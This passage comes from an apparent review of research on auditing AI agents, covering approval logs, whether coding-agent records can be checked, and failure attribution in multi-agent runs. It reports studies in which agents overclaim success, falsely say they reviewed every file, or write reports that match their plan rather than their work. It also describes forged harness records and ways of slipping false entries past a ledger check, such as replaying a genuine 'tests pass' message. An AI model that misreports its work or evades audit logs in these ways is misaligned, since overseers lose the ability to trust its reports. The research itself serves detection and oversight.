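The logged confirmation for the press email doesn't establish that Alvarez approved it. The agent's own chat interface wrote the entry, which consists of an account name and a time and doesn't record which recipient or attachment was on the screen. Alvarez may have confirmed exactly this email or a different version of it, or a colleague may have used the account. A faulty interface could also have logged a click that nobody made.

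The lemma applies here too. If only the agent's side records approvals, the same records could exist whether Alvarez approved the email or nobody did. Such a log therefore cannot support a claim that a person approved each email.

A grant is better evidence because the server records it independently of the agent, and because it names the recipient and the attachment, so an auditor can compare the approved email with the one that left the firm. Zhao bases the distinction on a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. According to that draft, confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and need a link to a grant. The draft creates no legal duty, and its list of minimum log fields includes the action that the agent requested but leaves out details such as the recipient. With only those fields, an auditor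 couldn't tell whether an email complied with P-7, which is the missing-field problem described in *Auditable Agents*.

The firm can fairly object that Alvarez may have read and approved the email to the press, in which case the original promise was true of that email. The verdict is only that the email violated P-7. A firm could write a policy that accepts clicks, but it would then find it much harder to prove that it had followed the policy. Because the verdict depends so heavily on the policy, the auditor and the firm need to agree on the policy before either looks at the records.

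Another objection is that a person should approve each email separately, not in batches. Zhao replies that constant requests may encourage automation bias, and that an auditor can still check a grant that covers a limited batch. This is plausible, but Zhao offers no measurements, and people can also approve a long batch without reading it.

### What stays out of reach

Some questions can't be answered even with complete records. Zhao lists the evidence needed to support six claims that companies commonly make, and what that evidence can't establish.

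| Claim | Evidence needed | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one we documented | Versions of the model, tools and controls in the log match those in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| Every external action is logged | Each action, with its details, matched in both directions against an independent record | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
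| A person approves every external transmission | A grant that a person approved, covering each action and its details | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy version in force, applied to the action and grant records | Rules about meaning |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures, a checkpoint that another party holds, and a record that the agent doesn't write | Whether the log is truly tamper-proof, and events that no second record covers |
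| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The exact version tested, results for each data source against a trivial baseline, and a rerun | Whether the result carries over to a new setting |

The approver's understanding matters most for the AI Act. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. A thousand logged approvals are not evidence of either, and if they were given one second apart, they would suggest the opposite. An auditor would have to examine the training and screen design, interview the overseers, or test whether they catch planted errors.

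Rules about meaning are difficult for another reason. Suppose P-7 also said that no email may disclose information that identifies a client. The gateway's hash proves which file left the firm, but nobody can tell from the hash what the file contained. Somebody would have to read the file and judge whether a job title and a town were enough to identify the client, and two careful readers might disagree. Keeping the full text of every email would make that check possible, but it would also create a large new store of confidential documents.

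Legal responsibility depends on contracts, employment rules and confidentiality law. As with nurse-318 and the infusion pump, only one person appears in the records, so a reader could easily blame Alvarez for the email to the press, even though the firm had allowed its agent to send attachments to any address without checking for a grant.

### Does Article 12 logging suffice?

The Act's brevity can be defended. Article 12 covers systems as different as exam scoring and medical devices, and no single list of fields would suit them all. It ties the log to a purpose and leaves the details to standards, which experts can revise more easily than a law. A provider that took the three purposes seriously would probably log approvals, since they are plainly relevant to monitoring an agent's operation.

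Zhao replies that Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records, or which writers, would settle a given claim. The email case supports this. The agent's log in state E is automatic, signed and intact, and could plausibly satisfy Article 12, but it can't support the firm's claim because only the agent's side writes to it. The reply is convincing against people who treat compliance with Article 12 as proof of what an agent did. It is less convincing as a criticism of the article itself, which is meant to support monitoring and traceability and contains no guarantee that outsiders can verify a company's claims. Zhao also hadn't been able to read either of the two draft standards, which may require more than the article does.

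*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that ordinary system logs don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It contends that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and errors doesn't capture. The text of Article 12 doesn't clearly support such a strict reading. But if regulators adopt it, companies will have to log much more about the people involved, who may object to the surveillance.

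Zhao wants guidance to require a named second writer for every type of consequential action, and regular comparison of the two records. The lemma strongly supports this, but the practical support is weaker so far, because Zhao wrote the five states as a teaching example and nobody has tried the method in a real audit. Zhao outlines a suitable test, which would plant known violations in a complete set of records and then delete fields, entries or the whole second record. It would measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they wrongly declared a claim contradicted, and how long each check took. The time matters because a firm whose agent sends thousands of emails a month would have to match every one before it could call its promise supported.

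## Coding agents: whether a reader can check the record

Zhao's email agent was an invented example, and the proof that its own log can never support the firm's promise applies to a mathematical model. Coding agents, which edit files, run commands and test programs for a developer, provide evidence from real software. A program called a harness runs the agent, passes messages between the language model and the computer, and writes the record of the run. Afterwards the developer has that record and the agent's final message about what it did.

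In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who wasn't there can check the record. They call a record hearsay if only its writer backs it up.

### Records, readers and altered copies

The experiment used five harnesses: three products for developers (Aider, Cline and OpenCode) and two research tools (SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent). Each harness worked on 14 programming tasks with a known fault. Eight recreated failures from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bugs from open-source projects. Every harness ran every task twice, for at most seven minutes, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, which gave 140 primary runs. The researchers repeated these with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then ran three of the harnesses 84 times in total with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

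The main readers were three language models, and human volunteers repeated parts of the work. A reader received the record of one run and two items the harness had not written: the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes. The reader had to list the agent's steps, name the fault, decide whether the agent had fixed it, and judge whether anyone had altered the record. The models also had to quote the passages that supported each answer.

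A program then looked up each quotation and labelled it by author. The agent's own words counted as narration. Anything else counted as corroborated, including tool output that the harness had filed. Quotations from the two outside items also counted as witnessed. In one run, a tool's output confirmed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote "All checks pass". Only a quotation from the tool's output counted as corroborated in this case. Five human annotators agreed with the program on 82 of 100 sampled quotations.

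To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers copied 115 of the primary records and made one change to each copy. They removed an entry, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or added one for something that never happened. They refined the changes over five rounds, until a Claude model that saw both copies side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time.

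| Reader | Runs in which it named the fault | Quotations that were corroborated | Quotations it thought were corroborated | Altered copies it called altered | Clean originals it called altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| Human volunteers | 11 of 14 | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

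The records were useful, since models that saw only the final code named the fault in at most 17% of runs. Three models, one of them DeepSeek-V4-Pro again, graded the answers. Human graders were somewhat stricter, so the true success rates may be lower. Sonnet 5 also had the advantage of reading runs it had driven itself. On the DeepSeek runs, it named the fault 83% of the time.

Between 16% and 22% of the models' quotations were witnessed, but this reveals little about the readers because they had only two witnessed items to quote. It is more informative that all three models overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues predicted a gap of at least 10 points for Sonnet 5, and the actual gap was 30. An auditor who asks a model how well supported its findings are should therefore expect too favourable an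 answer.

The readers were also poor at noticing tampering. Gemini flagged most of the altered copies but also two in five of the clean ones. Sonnet 5 distinguished them best but still missed half of the alterations. Clumsier changes would be easier to spot, but a harness that writes a false entry during the run can make it look like any other entry.

### Valid seals on false records

Dai and colleagues tested that case by adding a hash chain to Aider's record and modifying Aider to write a false record. In 14 runs, Aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a claim by the agent that "every test passes", which the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the records were already false when Aider wrote them.

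The researchers then asked Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro directly whether each record was a faithful account. Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 invented claims and DeepSeek flagged 11. Neither could reliably detect the missing replies. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, but it said the same of 11 of 14 honest records. A careful reader may become suspicious of a claim that tests passed when the record contains no test output, but there is often no similar clue that a message is missing.

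Researchers audited 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only audit log, but the framework itself writes it. The other 13 have no such log. The researchers had a language model read the source code and cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. People checked the audit only on other properties, so this finding depends on the models' reading of the code. Claude Code wasn't in the audit because its source isn't public.

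### The tool calls that SWE-agent left out

A harness can leave part of a run out of the saved record even if no one tampers with the record. SWE-agent, for example, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model's reply contains three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and sends the model a message requesting a single call. It saves neither the rejected reply nor that message in the record.

In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model sent to SWE-agent are missing from the saved records, affecting 19 of 28 runs. In 21 cases the model had sent several calls at once, in 14 it had used a setting that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and two remain unexplained. SWE-agent didn't run the calls it rejected, so a list of completed actions could still be accurate. But an investigator who wanted to know whether the model had tried to do something, such as delete a file, could get the wrong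 answer.

Dai and colleagues checked 365 unaltered records and found that 33 would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. All the misleading records look complete and orderly, so a reader cannot tell which records to distrust.

### Comparing two records in both directions

The researchers found these gaps because they had kept their own record. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so they logged both. All model traffic went through a logging program that stored each request and reply. Another log listed every process that started and every file that changed. Together these logs form a ledger, which makes the researchers' system a second writer. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they also prevented the harness from writing to the ledger's log of model traffic and processes, and from reaching the network except through the logging program.

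Two checks compare the ledger with the harness's record, message by message:

- **From ledger to record.** Any message in the ledger that is missing from the record is an omission. This check found SWE-agent's missing tool calls.
- **From record to ledger.** Any message in the record that is missing from the ledger is an invention or a rewrite. This check found Aider's false claim about the tests, because the ledger held the model's last reply and nothing after it.

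Together, the checks found all 28 of Aider's false statements. An auditor who compared the records in only one direction would have missed half of them.

The comparison needs rules for splitting each harness's record into messages, and a short list of exemptions for text the harness legitimately adds. The exemptions are a possible weak point, because a researcher can keep adding them until the false alarms disappear. On the DeepSeek runs, the checks found 109 of 115 alterations. They wrongly flagged one of the 115 clean records under the full list of exemptions, but 37 under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance.

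For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues therefore fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. In 15 of those clean records, they reported missing messages that SWE-agent had in fact omitted. Every clean record failed when the researchers compared it with the ledger of a different run, so the rules were not too lenient to flag anything. The researchers later tested Cline and OpenCode under the same rules. The checks found 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms, although the researchers had to correct how their scoring script read OpenCode's database.

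This is strong evidence for using a second writer, and the overhead is modest. The ledger needs to hold only about 8% more data than the record it checks, although the researchers' version took up nearly three times as much space as the record. The logging program delayed each call by about a millisecond.

The benefit came from the mechanical comparison. Giving the model readers the ledger along with the record did not make them better at naming the fault. The researchers didn't ask them to use the ledger to look for alterations, so it isn't known how well a reader would do that without the mechanical comparison.

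### What the ledger can miss

The ledger of model traffic holds only what passed between the harness and the model. A harness often doesn't send the output of an agent's last command back to the model, so it can falsify that output without creating a mismatch. One of the two missed alterations was made this way and changed a test result from "FAILED" to "PASSED". The process log holds only the exit code, a number a program returns to signal success or failure.

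Exit codes helped in a harder test of 14 runs, in which a modified harness was set to change a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The ledger's model traffic then contained the same false result. The exit codes revealed the change on all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, and caused no false alarms on 14 runs without tampering.

Dai and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the rules and the ledger, and had it try to slip one false entry into each of 100 records. The check caught all 65 entries with new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine message, because it tested only whether the message had ever occurred. A forger could therefore copy an early "tests pass" message to the end of a run, after a change that broke the tests. A one-line repair made after the first 50 attempts caught every false entry in the next 50, but it also flagged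 2 of 21 clean Cline records.

The company that runs the ledger could still falsify it, but OpenAI's stored copies of the model calls provided a check. All 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs matched the ledger exactly. For the later Cline and OpenCode runs, OpenAI returned no copy of about a quarter of the calls, so outsiders could not confirm those.

The tasks were also short, and a single team ran them all. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a similar design for systems with several agents. The design would also record messages between agents and changes to their memory. It numbers the entries on each channel so that gaps are visible, but like any separate recorder, it misses activity outside the channels it records.

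Even a complete ledger establishes only that the agent wrote "all tests pass", and somebody still has to check whether they did.

### Why a report can leave out most of the work

Developers often read only the agent's closing message. This self-report is the agent's own account, in words, of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs of real developers' sessions in a public collection called SWE-chat. They split each report into claims, matched the claims to logged actions and calculated

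omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to) / (all logged actions)

If a session has 59 actions and the report refers to four of them, omission is 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93. Across 5,115 sessions the average was 0.906, so a typical report mentioned about one action in eleven.

Much of this result follows from the length of the reports. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report on a 59-action session can't score below 0.93, however honest it is. The claim "Updated all three configuration files" would count as mentioning only one edit. The method also gives reading a file the same weight as changing it, although few developers want to hear about every file the agent opened.

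Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call it inevitable that reports are shorter than logs. A short report is misleading when it leaves out something the reader needs, such as a failed test, but the omission score doesn't measure the importance of what is left out. The score was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

The study also found, more worryingly, that when agents departed from their stated plan, their reports tended to match the plan more closely than the work. The comparison uses six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it can't establish that any particular statement was false. But a developer who reads a report that matches the plan may not realise that the agent did something else.

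### A failed check on a model judge

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false. When simple text matching couldn't link a claim to an action, they used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether the log supported the claim. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. They accepted only 36 of them, while the model accepted 66, and their verdicts matched the model's on 55.

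Some agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here the observed agreement was 0.556 and the agreement expected by chance was 0.455:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

This is far too low to rely on. The model classified 35.3% of claims as unsupported, and the paper reports that figure but draws no conclusion from it. The same model helped match claims to actions for the omission score. Since it tended to accept too many matches, true omission is probably somewhat higher than 0.906. The score also depends on logs written by the harness, so any action the harness failed to log can't count as omitted.

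In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used human judgement instead. One author annotated 435 reports from the same collection, and another verified the annotations. In 162 of the reports, or 37%, at least one claim contradicted the session's records or went beyond what they supported.

They also studied 339 claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had conceded the point. Some of these errors were minor, such as a report of 14 pending to-do items when there were ten. But in 69% of the claims the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the previous version. Because the tests and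 the health check were real, a reader who only glanced at the logs could easily believe both reports.

Models can judge claims better if they are told what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the session records and a guide to the common kinds of false claim. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%. The same team wrote the guide and the annotations, so an independent set of reports would be a better test.

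### Reviews that claim to cover every file

An agent overclaims when it reports work that it didn't do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured this in 12 models with five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of 100 files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each model was run 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

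The test for coverage was lenient, counting a file as opened if the agent saw a single line that appeared in no other file. Each of the eight commercial models could fit all the material in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers also asked the agent to explain how it had decided what to review, so brevity doesn't excuse a report that failed to mention the unopened files. They planted defects in the files to see what each review would miss.

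| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

67.9% of reviews were incomplete, and 80.4% of those were misleading because the agent either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. The misleading share of incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. In another run of the same task, Claude Opus 5 disclosed that it hadn't read some of the proofs, calling them "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

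The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that someone still had to check. Users don't get that warning when an agent falsely claims completeness.

Smyth and colleagues also required six of the models to delegate part of the reading to subagents, which are agents that the main agent directs. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 out of 600 when delegation was forbidden to 195 out of 600 when it was required. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. Users would still be better off, because misleading reviews fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%.

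These percentages don't describe agents in general, because the researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming. The researchers used a language model to classify each report as misleading or not. It gave the same classification all eight times for 91% of the incomplete runs, which is good evidence that it was consistent but not that it was correct.

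Rates of false success claims vary widely in other tests. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents that explicitly signal completion did so falsely in 75.8% of their failures on tasks with everyday apps. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control robots, three set-ups claimed success on 15% to 34% of their failed attempts. These figures are shares of failures, so they aren't comparable with the 37% of all reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim.

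None of these studies establishes that an agent meant to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, but they didn't test this. An agent might also lose track of what it has read. Even the reasoning it writes while working may not show which explanation is right.

An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion, although with so few reports the true error rate could still be above one in ten. A developer with little time should therefore check the claims of success first, starting with whether the log contains the test run, upload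 or file read that each claim depends on.

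## Failed agent runs: finding the step that caused the failure

When an AI agent fails at a task, its developer wants to know which step to fix. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run. Even if the transcript is complete and accurate, unlike some of the coding agents' records, a reader has to decide which of several dozen messages caused the failure, and two careful readers can pick different ones.

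### One wrong answer with two possible causes

In this invented run, a manager asks three cooperating agents for the company's sales in 2025. The right answer is €4.6 million.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | asks the researcher for the 2025 figure, and asks the checker to verify the year and the currency |
| 2 | Researcher | lists the finance folder, which has one file for 2024 and one for 2025 |
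| 3 | Researcher | opens the 2024 file and reports €4.1 million |
| 4 | Checker | confirms that the figure is in euros and approves it without checking the year |
| 5 | Planner | sends €4.1 million to the manager, as its software does with any approved figure |

A developer could fairly blame step 3, because the researcher opened the wrong file, or step 4, because the checker was supposed to catch this kind of mistake and nobody looked at the figure afterwards. A developer who blames step 3 would work on how the researcher picks files, while one who blames step 4 would rewrite the checker's instructions.

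Researchers use two main definitions of the decisive step, and here they give different answers. One is the earliest correctable error, the first step at which acting correctly would have saved the run. Let τ(i) be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step i. Then

decisive step = the smallest i for which τ(i) succeeds

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failed run can have several steps where a correction would have saved it. The paper selects the earliest of these because the annotation rules require it. For example, if correcting either step 3 or step 4 alone would have saved the run, the answer is step 3.

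The other definition is the point of no return, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*:

decisive step = the smallest t for which every possible continuation after step t fails

Step 4 is the decisive step because the checker could still have rejected the figure after step 3, but nothing could stop it after step 4. Chen and colleagues intend this result. Under their rules, an error that a later agent is responsible for catching isn't decisive until that agent misses it.

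### Why the transcript doesn't contain the answer

Both definitions depend on runs that never happened. The transcript shows that the checker approved €4.1 million, but not whether it would have approved €4.6 million or whether a rejection would have sent the researcher to the right file. A reader can only guess, though the guess may be well founded. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses a language model as the reader and states that the model approximates the definition "by reasoning over the logged trajectory". In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a label based only on reading the transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run.

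Language models also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so whether a corrected run would have succeeded is a matter of probability. There may be no step after which failure is certain, because an agent could always do something unlikely that rescues the task.

Sometimes no single step caused the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that failures often come from several errors that compound. If the planner had also sent the figure in the wrong currency, correcting either error alone would still leave a wrong answer, so there would be no earliest correctable error. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) instead divides responsibility among the steps by changing them and rerunning what follows. In a simulated system where two steps interacted to produce the outcome, the method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost nothing.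 Shah has so far validated the method only on simulations whose causes were known in advance.

### The Who&When benchmark

Most research on failure attribution starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Several people read each transcript, chose the earliest correctable error and settled their disagreements by discussion. A program assembled the agent teams for 126 of the runs, which average nine steps, and people designed the team for the other 58, which average 29.

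The benchmark came with three ways for a language model to read a transcript. *DAAF* (2026), which presents a later method, reports how often each of the three finds the exact step that caused the failure.

| Reading method | How the model reads | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | the whole transcript in one go | 22.2% | 1.7% |
| Step by step | one more step at a time, until it sees a decisive error | 30.2% | 24.1% |
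| Binary search | chooses the half with the error, then halves that again | 0.8% | 12.1% |

The original scores were low. Chen and colleagues quote 51% to 54% for naming the right agent and 12.5% to 13.5% for naming the exact step, and Shah puts the best step accuracy at about 14%. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that picking a step at random is right in about 12% of the short runs. Naming the agent is easier because a team has only a few members and each may act many times. In the invented run, a reader who blamed the researcher for step 2 would have the right agent but the wrong step.

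### When experts doubt the labels

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the prompt was part of the reason the scores were so low. Numbering the steps in the transcript and adding a short reminder of the instructions that the human annotators had followed raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long runs from 6% to 24%.

They then reviewed the labels on 29 of the long runs and found 14 of them uncertain, for reasons that sometimes overlapped:

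- In nine runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake.
- In five, two agents had failed together. In one of these, the lead agent told a web-browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
- In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels the reviewers considered certain but only 7% of the uncertain ones. GPT-4o matched 44% and 24%. The groups are small, and seeing where models disagreed with the labels could have influenced the reviewers. Still, GPT-5's large gap suggests that a good reader loses many points on questions with no clear answer.

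*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that there is often no single right step. Three experts independently marked every step they judged to have contributed to failure in 289 transcripts. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Models then produced ranked lists of suspect steps, which matched the experts' combined ranking far better than random lists did. The paper concludes that the low scores came from the design of earlier benchmarks rather than from weak models.

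That conclusion is too strong, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which allows more disagreement than asking for the one decisive step. When Chen and colleagues' annotators each had to choose one step, their agreement was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the agent, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Which step caused a failure is often ambiguous, but people who share a definition agree fairly well.

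### What a fuller transcript adds

Who&When transcripts record what each agent produced, but not everything it received. If the invented transcript lacked the planner's request to the checker, nobody could tell whether the checker had ignored an instruction to verify the year or had never received one. Chen and colleagues estimate that missing inputs prevent developers from reliably attributing at least 21% of the Who&When failures.

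TraceElephant is a benchmark built from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. It includes each agent's inputs and configuration, as well as the system's design. The results below are from a model that could search these records.

| What the model could use | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record, and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

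Missing data therefore accounts for much of the low scores, at least for the models Chen and colleagues used. But even with the full record, the model picked the wrong step in about 70% of runs. It did worst when the error came early. For Magentic-One, in which a lead agent directs several specialists, accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for errors in the last third. An early error may have no visible effect until much later, and by then the transcript contains many other things that look wrong.

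### How well current models do

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) gives scores for more recent models on Who&When.

| Model | Short runs, agent | Short runs, step | Long runs, agent | Long runs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
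| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The best models now find the exact step that caused the failure in about half of the short runs and nearly two-fifths of the long ones. The ranking of the models means little because the test set seems to be small. The percentages are consistent with 63 short runs and 28 long ones, and Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the long runs by one transcript.

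Zheng and colleagues mainly tested whether models detect the error internally but fail to name it. They ran transcripts through seven small open models and recorded the internal activity at the end of each step. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the labelled step from that activity. With the best prompt, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters named the step in 14% of short runs, while the probe found it in 48%. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". They also strengthened the link between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the error and the parts that write the answer, which raised this model's score to 30%.

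The probe had an advantage, though, because it learned from labelled examples and the prompted model didn't. The probe could have learned what labelled steps in this benchmark tend to look like without detecting any error. The probe on a Qwen model one-fourteenth the size still found 37%, and a model that small probably doesn't follow these transcripts that well. The results show that the activity contains information about the labels, but saying that the model "knows" them is probably an overstatement.

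### Testing a suspect by changing it

A developer can test a suspected step by changing it and running the system again from there, rather than arguing over the transcript. Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, splits a failed run into its separate attempts and has a language model name a suspected step in each. It then edits the lead agent's plan or instructions at that point and reruns the rest three times. DoVer counts the suspicion as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two reruns but get hardly any closer to the answer.

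Ma and colleagues couldn't test the published Who&When failures this way, because a log of messages isn't enough to restart a system. They had to rerun the Who&When tasks, which come from the question sets AssistantBench and GAIA, and save the system's state at every step. They also added more of GAIA's easiest questions.

| Tasks | Suspects tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
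|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

One refuted suspicion was that a browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent opened the file when told to, but it had already done so in the original run, and the task failed again. In most of the inconclusive tests, the agents didn't carry out the edit. In one, the lead agent told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen instead. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and fixed the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of the inconclusive cases.

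A successful rerun is better evidence than a reader's opinion, but it doesn't prove that the edited step caused the original failure. New instructions can rescue a run by working around an earlier mistake. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores diagnoses by whether acting on them helps, acknowledges that an effective change doesn't necessarily identify the earliest cause. A rerun may also succeed by luck, so the tester should rerun the system without the edit for comparison.

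Restarting a run from a saved state can be inaccurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then restored each state five times. The restored copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The five copies always agreed with each other, so a tester who compared only the copies would miss the problem. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, and including it removed every difference. The experiment used no language model, and the final score was the same every time, so the effect on real agents is unknown.

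### Measuring where the chance of success falls

With enough restarts, researchers can replace "would have succeeded" with a measured probability. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define V(t) as the agent's chance of success if it continues from the end of step t. The share of the failure that belongs to step t is

share = (V(t − 1) − V(t)) / V(0)

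Suppose the three agents in the sales example start with a 0.8 chance of success, which falls to 0.5 after step 3 and to 0 after step 4. Step 3 accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8 lost, so the two steps that could fairly be blamed share the responsibility, with 37.5% going to step 3 and 62.5% to step 4.

Shen and colleagues restarted 47 failed runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified from different steps, using an average of 331 restarts per run. They rebuilt the state at each step by repeating the recorded commands, and excluded any run whose output didn't match the record. In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop in the success rate made up at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the success rate fell gradually. The largest drop usually came early, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. In one run, a routine file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong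 part of the program. Restarts from before that step succeeded 9 times out of 32, but none from after it succeeded.

Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the same transcripts and produced 162 labels for the first mistake. Only seven of these labels marked the step where the chance of success fell most, and at 107 it didn't fall at all. A human software engineer did little better, with no drop at five of the ten labels that Shen and colleagues tested.

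Some of the 107 labels may still be right, because V measures a step against the agent's own usual behaviour. If the researcher in the sales example always opened the 2024 file first, its chance of success would already reflect that habit, and step 3 would show no drop. Opening that file would still be a mistake, and correcting it would still have saved the run. The measurements are more useful than the labels for deciding when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues calculate that abandoning runs at the best measured point and starting from scratch would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, while doing so at the steps the models labelled would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08.

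Even hundreds of restarts rarely identify one exact step. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves with a known largest drop, it found the right step only 28% of the time. Curves often have several small drops of similar size, and chance determines which one looks largest.

### Weak readers, missing data or no single answer

Zhao and colleagues point out that a low score alone is not enough to tell whether the record or its reader is at fault. On Who&When, step accuracy on the short runs rose from about 14% to about half with the same transcripts and labels, so weak models and poor prompts must explain much of the early failure. But the benchmark has been public since 2025, and newer models may have been trained on some of its answers.

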